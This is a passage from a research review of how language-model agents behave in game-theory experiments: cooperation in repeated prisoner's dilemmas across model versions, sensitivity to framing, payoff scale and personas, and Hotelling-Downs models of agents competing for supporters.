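Three of the Claude models cooperated in more than half of their last rounds, and two of them cooperated as often then as they had earlier in the game. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54 per cent to zero in the last round. These differences only partly match who developed the models, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved like Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by almost half.

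Gemini's pattern fits the incentive view well. Against tit-for-tat, with the standard payoffs, a player that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is equilibrium play, but against this opponent it would earn 18 points fewer than defecting only in the last round. A self-interested player could choose either pattern, depending on what it expected the other player to do.

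The expectation of later benefits cannot justify cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate as a "terminal value", something they pursue for its own sake. This fits their written reasoning, which mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, the last round. But Affonso also accepts that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these decisions, and the study's evidence does not show which explanation is right. In round ten, a model needs only the first step of backward induction, noticing that no round follows, so defecting brings no later penalty.

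A habit of copying the opponent's previous move would also produce these numbers. Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after its opponent cooperated and defected after its opponent defected. If it kept doing this to the end, it would cooperate in the last round with every opponent that was still cooperating, whether or not it valued the outcome.

A model can also appear generous because it has trouble with the prompt. Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2 against an opponent that always defected. When the prompt included the full history of play, Llama 2 learned to defect at first, but gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Testing only with the full history might have made the model seem extremely forgiving.

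One way to tell a value from a mistake is to give the model the missing piece of reasoning and see whether its choice changes. Akata and colleagues did something like this with GPT-4, telling it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, so its earlier refusal to cooperate did not come from failing to predict that the other player would cooperate. An equivalent test for the Claude models would remind them that this is the last round and that defecting earns more points. If they still cooperated, a failure of reasoning would be a much less likely explanation.

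The stakes in these games are also very low. A model that cooperates in the last round against tit-for-tat gives up 2 of a possible 32 points. Even if the Claude models value cooperation, the test doesn't show how much they would give up for it.

### Changes between versions

If training produces these dispositions, new training should be able to change them. Affonso's results show large changes between versions of the same model line.

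| Line of models | Cooperation rate, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
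| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became much more so. Within OpenAI's Mini line, cooperation fell eightfold. Affonso reports a 33-fold decline, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. If a firm replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, its agent would go from defecting in about 50 to 94 per cent of rounds.

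GPT-5.4 partly reverses OpenAI's decline in cooperation. Affonso suggests that larger models within a generation cooperate more, perhaps because they can represent more of the cooperative norms in their pretraining text. Size alone can't explain the results, since GPT-5.3, also one of the nine larger models, cooperated in only 23 per cent of rounds. GPT-5.4 played only the programmed strategies, while GPT-5 Mini and Nano faced other models too, so part of the apparent recovery may come from easier opponents. Google's upward trend also ended, with Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperating about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro even though both played the same programmed strategies.

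These shifts support the claim that training matters. The games and prompts stayed the same while the models changed, so something about the models must have caused the difference. But the shifts also suggest that a disposition may not outlast a model version, because the developer may remove it in the next one, possibly without intending to. Anthropic's models were stable, but only across the step from version 4.5 to 4.6. An agent's tendency to become extreme when it competes for supporters might also change between versions, so a test on one version would be weak evidence about the next.

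The results don't show which part of training is responsible. Affonso points to Anthropic's use of written principles in training as a possible reason for its models' consistency, but says observational data cannot establish the cause. Developers differ in their pretraining text, training examples, rewards and model sizes, and they often change several of these at once. Fine-tuning one model and measuring its play before and after can isolate a cause much better than comparing finished models.

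### Why recent models defect in one study and cooperate in another

Affonso's results seem to conflict with those of Tewolde and colleagues, whose five newer models almost always defected in single-round dilemmas. The choice of models can't fully explain this, because both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table compares the conditions for those two models.

| | Tewolde and colleagues, unmodified games | Affonso |
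|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Ten, stated in the prompt |
| Goal in the prompt | Maximise total points | None; the prompt gives rules, payoffs and history |
| Opponents | Language models | Programmed strategies for both; Gemini also played language models |
| Sonnet 4.5's cooperation | Almost none | 69% overall, 32% in round ten |
| Gemini 3 Flash's cooperation | Almost none | 57% overall, with a sharp fall in round ten |

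The number of rounds explains most of the conflict. When Tewolde and colleagues had these models repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no known end, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.81 points a round and Gemini 3 Flash 1.77, close to the 2 points each player gets for mutual cooperation. The models therefore mostly cooperated, although they had defected with the same goal when no further rounds would follow.

The fairest comparison is between Tewolde and colleagues' single round and Affonso's tenth, since no further round follows either. For Gemini 3 Flash, the conflict between the two sets of results then largely disappears. For Sonnet 4.5, it shrinks by about half: the model cooperated in 69 per cent of all rounds and 32 per cent of last rounds, but almost never in a single-round game. A tenth round still differs from a single round because the model's partner may have cooperated in the previous nine,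 and a model that tends to reciprocate would respond to that.

The instruction probably explains some of the remainder. GPT-4o almost always cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt set no goal, but only about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, where the prompt set one. The payoffs and wording also differed, and Tewolde and colleagues let models choose a probability for each action, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop. Claude Sonnet shows a similar contrast between the two studies, but the model version also changed, from 3.7 to 4.5.

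An instruction to maximise points does not always produce defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave GPT-4o mini this instruction, and it still cooperated 96 per cent of the time when the game had only a 25 per cent chance of continuing. Some models also cooperate when they will not play the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested open-source models in games where the partner changed from round to round, and told the models about the changes. Several of the models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for people in comparable experiments.

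The two studies therefore conflict much less than they seem to from their headline figures. But Tewolde and colleagues did not test the models that matter most for the dispositional view: Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These were the only three models in the other study that cooperated in more than half of their last rounds. Testing them in a single-round game, with and without the instruction to maximise points, would show whether their cooperation depends on a partner's past behaviour, on the absence of an assigned goal, or on neither.

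## The view that results depend on how the game is presented

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking almost always cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) gave it a single-round prisoner's dilemma with a different prompt, and it cooperated only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time in the first study and 22 per cent in the second. Defection was the dominant action in both.

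On a third view, results like these show that researchers have not yet measured either the effect of payoffs or a model's disposition, because agents respond to the whole text of a prompt and the payoffs are a small part of it. If a model acted on payoffs or had a stable tendency to cooperate, it would cooperate about equally often however the same game was presented. A cooperation rate may therefore describe only how one model reacts to one prompt.

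### Equivalent games, different choices

Zheng and colleagues adapted their prompts from an experiment on people so that they could compare the models with human players. They told each model that it was a university student who would earn money for its points. Some games had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. In others, the chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters. A game with no chance of a second round is the same as a one-round game, only described differently, so the cooperation rates should match.

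| Cooperation, in per cent | "One round" | "Zero chance of another round" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Six models, average | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| Other four models, average | 8.6 | 9.4 |

People treated the two descriptions alike. The models' average cooperation rate doubled, almost entirely because of the two Claude models. Each model's rate comes from only 32 choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 12 cooperative choices to all 32, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

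Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning future rounds prompts cooperation even when no more rounds will follow. Players earned 65 points each for mutual cooperation, 35 each for mutual defection, and 100 for defecting on a cooperator. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 54 per cent. When the chance rose from 50 to 75 per cent, crossing that threshold, people's cooperation rose from 27 to 38 per cent, while the models' stayed at 38 per cent. The models seem to have reacted to the mention of future rounds and not to how likely they were, which fits this explanation. Another possible cause is that the models carried over behaviour from longer games, since each session included all three chances of continuing and, in half the sessions, the zero-chance games came last.

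The description of the player can affect cooperation more than the description of the game. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, wrote the same strategic persona (a short account of the character a model should play) in several formats. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They cooperated 98 per cent of the time with the plain version and 23 per cent with the more descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the framing of the game itself, for example by adding moral language, changed the four models' cooperation rates by only 3 to 19 points.

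Part of GPT-5.2's 75-point change came from the interaction between the two copies. Against four simple programmed strategies, the same rewrite changed its cooperation by 27 points on average. When two copies play each other, a persona that makes one slightly more likely to defect does the same to the other, and each defection can provoke more. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues also found an effect in a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions, where writing the personas as prose instead of bullet points changed how strongly GPT-5.2 agents clustered with like-minded ones.

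A sceptic can object that two descriptions of a character never mean exactly the same thing. The descriptive persona may have suggested a more ruthless player, and GPT-5.2 may have played that part correctly. To avoid this objection, researchers need a change in presentation that provably leaves the game the same.

### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

In the standard theory of utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, the unit of utility is arbitrary, just as a length can be measured in metres or feet. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number λ therefore doesn't change which action is best. If 5 is better than 3, then 5λ is better than 3λ, and the same holds for averages over uncertain outcomes. The minimum chance of another round that makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a Grim player also stays at one half, since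 it is 2/4 with the standard payoffs and 2,000/4,000 with payoffs a thousand times larger.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested whether multiplying all of a game's payoffs by the same number changes how models play. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by a factor λ, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompts in five languages and told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The main results cover five models and 200,000 decisions.

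The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show the persona effect, which is the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation | Persona effect, λ of 0.1 or less | Persona effect, λ of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
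| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 points | −30 points |

Every model failed the test, though Claude and Qwen moved by less than 10 points. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, GPT barely changed, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. At every scale, a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated more when called cooperative. Huynh and colleagues report it separately because its provider had labelled it a preview, which makes the run hard to reproduce.

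The prompt's story about two suspects under interrogation may explain some of the reversals. A "cooperative" suspect could be one who cooperates with the police, which in this game is defection. Huynh and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for Qwen's and Grok's results. It can't by itself explain Claude's and Gemini's, because the story was the same at every scale and only the numbers changed.

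GPT and Grok generally cooperated more as the stakes rose, with most of the increase at or below the original scale. A defender of one of the other views might say that scale could reasonably matter to a model that cares about more than points. But suppose an agent places a fixed value on cooperating, equal to 3 units of penalty. At λ = 0.1, defecting saves it 0.2 or 0.4 units, depending on what the other player does, so it cooperates. At λ = 10, defecting saves it 20 or 40 units, so it defects. This agent cooperates less as the stakes rise, whereas GPT and Grok did roughly the reverse. Grok's cooperation also fell from 88 per cent at λ = 10 to 65 per cent at 100, then rose to 87 per cent at 1,000, which no steady attitude to high stakes would produce.

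Why the payoff scale affects cooperation remains unknown. Grok's cooperation varied by 76 points across scales in the first round, before the agents had any history to react to, so the printed numbers and instructions must have caused the difference. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 moved Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation by about ten points, while adding a decimal place without changing the size of the payoffs moved it by only about one. This suggests that decimal formatting explains little of the effect in that model, even though small decimals are rarer than whole numbers in text about rewards and models split them into different tokens.

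These conclusions come from the latest version of the paper, which covers five newer models. In an earlier version, based on three older models and three scales, the researchers concluded that higher stakes make language models more cooperative and took this as a sign of alignment training. In the latest version, the models do not all change in the same direction as the stakes rise, and the researchers name no cause. Averaging the five models would have hidden much of this difference, since their average varies by only 15 points while Grok alone varies by 64.

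The language of the prompt also made a large difference. At the original scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French and 50 per cent in Vietnamese. At λ = 0.1, Grok cooperated 24 per cent of the time in English and 74 per cent in Vietnamese. The Arabic and Chinese results are harder to interpret because those prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. Differences between languages may therefore come from the translation rather than the language itself. This flaw does not undermine the scaling test, because the wording within each language stayed the same at every scale.

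Most of these models are small, fast versions, and the Grok model ran without special reasoning, so stronger models might pass. Until someone tests them, researchers who promise an agent one point for each supporter it wins should also try 0.01 and 100 points.

### Whether agents can follow the game

A model may respond to wording because it cannot work out the payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested for this before interpreting any choices. Its game represents a race between AI companies. In each round, a company develops safely and advances 1 step, or unsafely and advances 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival does. After the fifth round, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. When the race ends, the leader wins 100 points but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything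 it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the leader developed unsafely.

To play well, an agent must track several quantities. For example, when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a company that has chosen Unsafe in three of six rounds has advanced 7.5 steps and faces a 30 per cent chance of a setback if it wins. Choosing Unsafe once more brings it to 9 steps and raises the risk to about 34 per cent. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, questions of this kind and collected 685 answers.

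| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the final scores | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model got the rules right but could rarely identify where the race stood or what a choice was worth. Testing it only on the rules would have overstated its understanding of the game. Its choices in later rounds are therefore poor evidence of how it weighs risk against reward.

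In 30 races, the prompt included a card with the correct immediate payoff, progress and risk for each combination of choices. Unsafe choices rose from 52.0 per cent without the card to 60.8 per cent with it, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the true effect could be small. Only 3.3 per cent of first-round choices differed, so most of the divergence built up later. The average payoff hardly changed (42.8 without the card and 42.2 with it), which suggests that poor arithmetic was not the model's only problem. The card also made the prompt longer and drew attention to immediate gains, so it changed how the game was presented as well as helping with the calculations.

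Pham and colleagues also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. Play differed between a story and a plain version of the game in six comparisons when P meant Safe, but in none when Q did. This result gives only limited support to the presentation view, because the model had failed the comprehension check for this experiment too, updating the state correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time. The design also did not fully separate the choice of letters from the order of the repetitions.

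The researchers ran these checks only on Qwen2.5-7B, which is far weaker than current models. Claude Opus 5's play suggests a much better grasp of the game. It chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. The paper's evolutionary benchmark, which estimates the strategies that would spread in a population, gives rates of Unsafe play of 99 and 2 per cent for the same conditions. A model could hardly produce that pattern without using the stated risk. Weak models may therefore be sensitive to presentation partly because they don't understand the game well, a problem that stronger models may have overcome.

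### Hints in the prompt

Prompts can also suggest the behaviour that researchers later report. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that agents running Google's Gemini Pro tended to cooperate in two economic games, and attributed this largely to reasoning about fairness.

In the first game, agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent's share equals its bid divided by the total of all bids, and it pays its bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, an agent that bids x against a bid of y earns 2x/(x + y) − x. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. The low bids are not an equilibrium, because an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could raise its own to about 0.35 and earn about 1.2.

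The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. When they told agents to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore the future, play settled at the Nash equilibrium. When they told agents to maximise their total over several rounds, the agents changed their actions only slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. The agents clearly cooperated when the researchers explained how lower bids would benefit everyone. In that prompt, the researchers suggested a strategy that included "bidding significantly lower than the Nash Equilibrium to signal your intent to cooperate", and told agents to match low bids and punish exploitation.

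This prompt describes the cooperative strategy almost completely, so the low bids are mainly evidence that Gemini can follow advice. The hints seem to account for most of the cooperation, because agents given the plainer multi-round prompt, which told them only that the game would repeat, did not reliably find the cooperative outcome. Removing the explanation, the signalling advice and the advice on punishment one at a time would show how much each contributed. Agents can show restraint without hints in some games, since Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept prices high without any.

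The second game was Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. In one version, each of two firms earns its quantity times the difference between 15 and the total quantity. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1. The agents started at 5, one cut its output to 4 in the second round, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth.

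Incentives explain behaviour at the end of the game better than fairness does. In a run with a known end, one agent raised its output to 4.5 in the second-to-last round and then to 5.25 in the last, exactly the quantity that earned it the most in that round. An agent that valued fairness for its own sake would have had no reason to produce more just because the game was about to end.

Yao and colleagues also changed what the agents could see. With more than two agents, cooperation developed when each agent saw every other agent's action, but play became erratic when agents saw only the total. An agent's profit depends only on its own action and the total, so the payoffs were the same in both cases. But the total doesn't show which agent has stopped cooperating, and an agent needs to know that to match or reward particular partners.

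### Differences between models that survive rewording

Wording alone cannot explain why models given the same prompt behave differently, as when Claude cooperates and GPT-5 Nano defects in the same experiment. A single prompt might happen to suit one model, but that explanation is less plausible when the difference persists across many games and labels. Affonso's models differed enormously across 38 games, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues reworded the game.

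*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this reply more broadly. It presents 490 prisoner's dilemmas as realistic stories, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action in 98 per cent of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. Accidental phrasing in one or two prompts could not produce a gap that large across hundreds of stories. However, the stories share a style because GPT-5.1 generated all of them.

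The data from Huynh and colleagues also support the reply. The choice of model accounts for 45 per cent of the variance in average cooperation across combinations of model, language and scale, while the effect of scale shared across models accounts for only 6 per cent. But another 35 per cent comes from models responding differently to scale and to language, so one way models differ is in how they react to presentation. These averages also combine the cooperative and selfish personas, whose effects were often much larger.

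Affonso's agents played ten rounds for points, while Cobben and colleagues asked for a single decision in a story. Comparing the two shows how far a model's cooperation carries over from one format to another.

| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's games | Cooperation in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
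| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 49% |

The Claude models cooperate most in both formats, which is good evidence of a disposition to cooperate. The Gemini and GPT-5 models swap ranks between the formats. Game theory can explain Gemini's drop, because a single decision has no later rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in Affonso's last round either. It cannot explain why the GPT-5 models cooperated far more when they had less to gain from it. These models may treat a contest for points as a game to win, and a story about weapons or medicine as a decision that could harm people. If so, their behaviour in abstract games is a poor guide to what they would do in a public argument.

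## When competition for supporters rewards extreme positions

If an agent wants only supporters and always finds the position that wins the most of them, its position depends only on its audience, its rivals and the rules it has to follow, not on the quirks of real language models. Such an agent's position can become extreme only if the conditions of the median voter theorem fail.

### Two candidates and voters who all vote

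In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling studied how shops choose locations along a line, and observed that American political parties also make their platforms as alike as they can. Anthony Downs later developed the idea into a theory of elections.

Put opinions on a line from 0 to 1. One candidate stands at l and the other at r, further to the right, and everyone votes for the nearer one. The midpoint (l + r)/2 then divides the two groups of supporters. If F(x) is the share of voters at or to the left of x, the vote shares are

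left candidate: F((l + r)/2), right candidate: 1 − F((l + r)/2).

When voters are spread evenly, F(x) = x. Against a rival at 0.5, a candidate at 0.7 wins the 40 per cent of voters to the right of 0.6. Moving to 0.6 raises its share to 45 per cent, and moving to 0.51 raises it to 49.5 per cent. The candidate keeps the voters on its own side when it moves, because it is still closer to them than the rival is.

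The median voter theorem extends this to any spread of opinion. Börgers, Boghosian and colleagues (2023), in *A blue sky bifurcation in the dynamics of political candidates*, give a short proof that the candidate nearer the median voter wins. That candidate is also nearer to the half of the electorate on the other side of the median from the rival. A candidate at the median therefore gets at least half the vote against any rival. In an equilibrium both candidates must get at least half, so they tie. If either stood away from the median, the other could win outright by moving to the median, so both must stand at the median.

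The theorem holds even when most voters are near the two ends. In *A computational model of spatial politics*, Campbell and Ackland (2026) simulated parties competing over two issues, with voters in two separate clusters. Two competing parties still moved to the centre, so a polarised audience is not enough to make competitors extreme.

### Voters who can stay at home

Under full turnout, a voter at the far left has to accept a centrist if the only alternative is further right. Hotelling had already noticed that remote customers might instead buy less, so a seller might keep its distance from a rival if that brought in enough of them. *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (Cohen and Peleg, 2019) points out that Downs, too, expected some extremists to abstain rather than vote for a centrist.

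In an example electorate, 40 per cent of voters are at 0.1, 20 per cent at 0.5 and 40 per cent at 0.9. If everyone votes, both candidates go to the median, 0.5. If people vote only for a candidate no more than 0.3 away, two candidates who each want as many votes as possible can settle at 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows the votes the left candidate would get at every position it could take while its rival stays at 0.6.

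| Left candidate's position | Who votes for it | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Left camp and half the centre | 50% |
| Below 0.4 | Left camp | 40% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Centre | 20% |
| 0.6 | Half the centre and half the right camp | 30% |
| Above 0.6 | Right camp | 40% |

The candidate at 0.4 cannot gain by moving, and by symmetry neither can the other candidate. Everyone votes in this equilibrium, but the candidates stay apart because their supporters could abstain. If both stood at 0.5, neither camp would vote and each candidate would get 10 per cent. Full turnout therefore does not show that abstention is irrelevant.

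If voters accept only candidates within 0.1 of their own position, no candidate can reach two groups. The candidates settle near the two larger groups, one between 0 and 0.2 and the other between 0.8 and 1. Each gets 40 per cent of voters, and the centre abstains. A candidate that moved would get 20 per cent at the centre and nothing in the gaps between groups. Near the rival's group, it would get at most the 40 per cent it already has, and only if it stood closer to those voters than the rival did.

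Extremity, the distance from 0.5, is therefore 0 if voters accept any candidate, 0.1 if they accept only candidates within 0.3 of their own position, and at least 0.3 if that limit is 0.1. For limits between 0.2 and 0.4, each candidate moves as close to the centre as its own camp will accept. Below 0.2, no candidate can keep both its camp and the centre.

These results also depend on what the candidates want. A candidate that cared only about beating its rival would move from 0.4 to 0.65, where it would take the right camp, leave the rival with just the centre, and win by 40 per cent to 20. *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction* (Shen and Wang, 2016) gives a similar case, in which voters within reach of both candidates pick one at random. A losing candidate with a third of the vote can tie by copying the leader's position, although both then get only a quarter.

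Downs argued that parties would not move past each other's positions like this, because voters would stop believing them. An AI agent posting from a new account has less reputation to lose.

### How turnout responds

In practice, support usually fades with distance instead of stopping at a fixed limit. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026), each voter has a private cost of voting, such as the time it takes, and votes for the nearer candidate only if that candidate is nearer by more than this cost. If positions and costs are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, 30 per cent of the voters who are 0.3 closer to one candidate than to the other will vote. If the candidates take the same position, nobody votes, because nobody cares which of them wins.

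The left candidate's vote is

l(r − l) + (r − l)²/4.

The first term covers voters to the left candidate's left, who all see the full gap between the candidates. The second covers voters between that candidate and the midpoint. Moving left widens the gap, which raises turnout among the first group, but loses support among voters in the middle. The two effects balance at l = r/3. With the matching condition for the right candidate, the equilibrium is at 1/4 and 3/4, and three-eighths of the electorate votes.

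Wolf and Meir show that in their model, candidates' extremity depends on how much turnout rises, in proportion, when the gap between them widens. Low turnout alone does not make them extreme. If half the electorate would never vote whatever the candidates did, every position would earn half as many votes as before, so the best position would be unchanged. In one example, turnout falls from 37.5 to 26.9 per cent while the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.42. Most of those still voting are committed, so a candidate gains little by exciting them.

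Wolf and Meir then add alienation, meaning that voters also lose interest the further their own candidate is from them. If α is the weight on that distance, the equilibrium gap in the evenly spread case is (2 + α)/(4 + α). The gap grows from 0.5 without alienation to 0.6 when α is 1, and approaches the whole length of the scale as α increases.

Caring about the rival's votes instead draws the candidates closer together. If a candidate counts each vote for its rival as a loss of β votes, the gap between them without alienation is (1 − β)/2, which shrinks towards zero as β approaches 1. A wider gap also increases turnout among the rival's supporters, which matters only to a candidate that counts the rival's votes against its own. An agent rewarded for its total number of followers may therefore take a more extreme position than one rewarded for its lead over a rival.

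One objection is that these voters act as though their vote decided the election. In an earlier model by the economist John Ledyard, voters consider how likely their vote is to matter, and the candidates converge. The objection is weaker online, because people who follow an account get its posts whatever anyone else does.

In Cohen and Peleg's model, voters are spread evenly along a scale, and each has a randomly drawn limit on how far away an acceptable candidate can be. When the limit is the same in both directions, their formulas imply that two candidates at the centre gain by moving apart if fewer than half the voters at the ends of the scale would accept a centrist. Cohen and Peleg suggest that online echo chambers shorten these limits, which would make separation more likely.

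Abstention can also allow parties to swap sides when they care about policy as well as winning. Ray and Pai (2026), in *Single-Peakedness Does Not Prevent Leapfrogging under Abstention*, study parties that put winning first but prefer some policies to others. If the same people vote whatever the platforms, the left party's platform cannot be to the right of the right party's ideal policy in equilibrium while the right party's platform is to the left of the left party's ideal. When platforms affect who votes, this swap can be an equilibrium. In their four-voter example, everyone votes, but the swap is an equilibrium only because some changes of platform would change who votes.

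### Rivals at the ends of the scale

Extreme supporters may also leave for someone more extreme. In *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021) let voters choose between two strategic candidates, fixed alternatives at the ends of the scale, and abstention. Depending on how opinion is distributed, the strategic candidates meet at the median, settle between the two peaks of opinion, or become more extreme than the peaks to avoid losing their most extreme voters to the fixed alternatives.

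Jones and colleagues also ran the model on two sets of American opinion data. In the first, the median was about 0.42 and the candidates settled near 0.25 and 0.51. In the second, based on Twitter users, the median was about 0.57 and the candidates settled near 0.2 and 0.65. Realistic opinion data can therefore produce divergence in the model, but these results are weak evidence about actual candidates because the researchers chose plausible settings for voter behaviour rather than estimating them from votes.

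### Sudden jumps

A small change in the audience can greatly change the best position. Börgers and colleagues model voters clustered at −1 and 1. The share of voters who support the nearer candidate falls with distance d as e^(−d/γ), where γ measures their loyalty. Both candidates move gradually in whichever direction gains votes, and the left one responds ten times as strongly as the right one.

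The left candidate stays on the left when γ, the measure of voter loyalty, is 3.78, but moves all the way across to join its rival on the right when γ is 3.8. That increase in γ raises support among voters at distance 1 from 76.8 to 76.9 per cent, which is too small a difference for a survey to detect.

The jump happens because the left candidate's vote has a local peak near its own cluster, where a small step in either direction loses votes. As loyalty rises, the peak disappears and the candidate can move right without losing votes. With a single cluster of voters, the best position changes gradually. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for divided audiences, where people also worry most about extremity. The result also depends on how the agent searches. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model in small steps and might leave it at a local peak, while an agent that compared distant positions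 before posting could find a better position.

### Many competitors

With more than two competitors, the centre becomes a bad position. When voters are spread evenly along a line, three parties have no equilibrium, because the outer two gain by moving inwards until they squeeze the middle one, which then does better by jumping to the outside. On Campbell and Ackland's two-issue map, where each issue runs from −1 to 1 and voters are spread evenly, the parties' average distance from the centre was 0.02 with two parties, 0.35 with three and 0.51 with five.

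When there are very many competitors, their positions become predictable again. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analyses games in which each person goes to the nearest of n competitors and there are a limited number of favourite positions. Once n is large enough, every competitor stands exactly on somebody's favourite position. The share of competitors at each position approaches the share of people who favour it, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Frongillo and colleagues call these outcomes "extreme" in a technical sense that includes competitors standing on a centrist's favourite position.

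For example, in the electorate of 40, 20 and 40 per cent, five competitors can settle with two at 0.1, one at 0.5 and two at 0.9, so that each gets 20 per cent. If a competitor at 0.1 moved to 0.5, it would share the centre and get 10 per cent. If it moved to 0.9 instead, it would get about 13 per cent. How far voters are willing to go no longer matters, since every voter has a competitor at their own position.

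The average extremity of these five competitors is 0.32, the same as that of the voters. If 80 per cent of voters were at the centre and 10 per cent in each camp, eight of ten competitors would settle at the centre and one in each camp, and their average extremity would be only 0.08. When many competitors enter, some take extreme positions if part of the audience is extreme, but the typical competitor doesn't become more extreme than the typical member of the audience.

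### What an attention market resembles

People scrolling through a feed can ignore every account in it, and many accounts compete for their attention. An attention market is therefore closer to the models with abstention and many competitors than to a two-candidate election with full turnout. Those models predict that agents will spread out across the audience's range of opinions.

Unlike voters, people online can also support several competitors at once. If they follow every account they find acceptable, the number of followers an agent gets does not depend on its rivals. In the example with a limit of 0.3, any position from 0.2 to 0.4 reaches the left camp and the centre, 60 per cent of the audience, however many other agents are there. Agents then have no reason to differ, and could crowd on one side.

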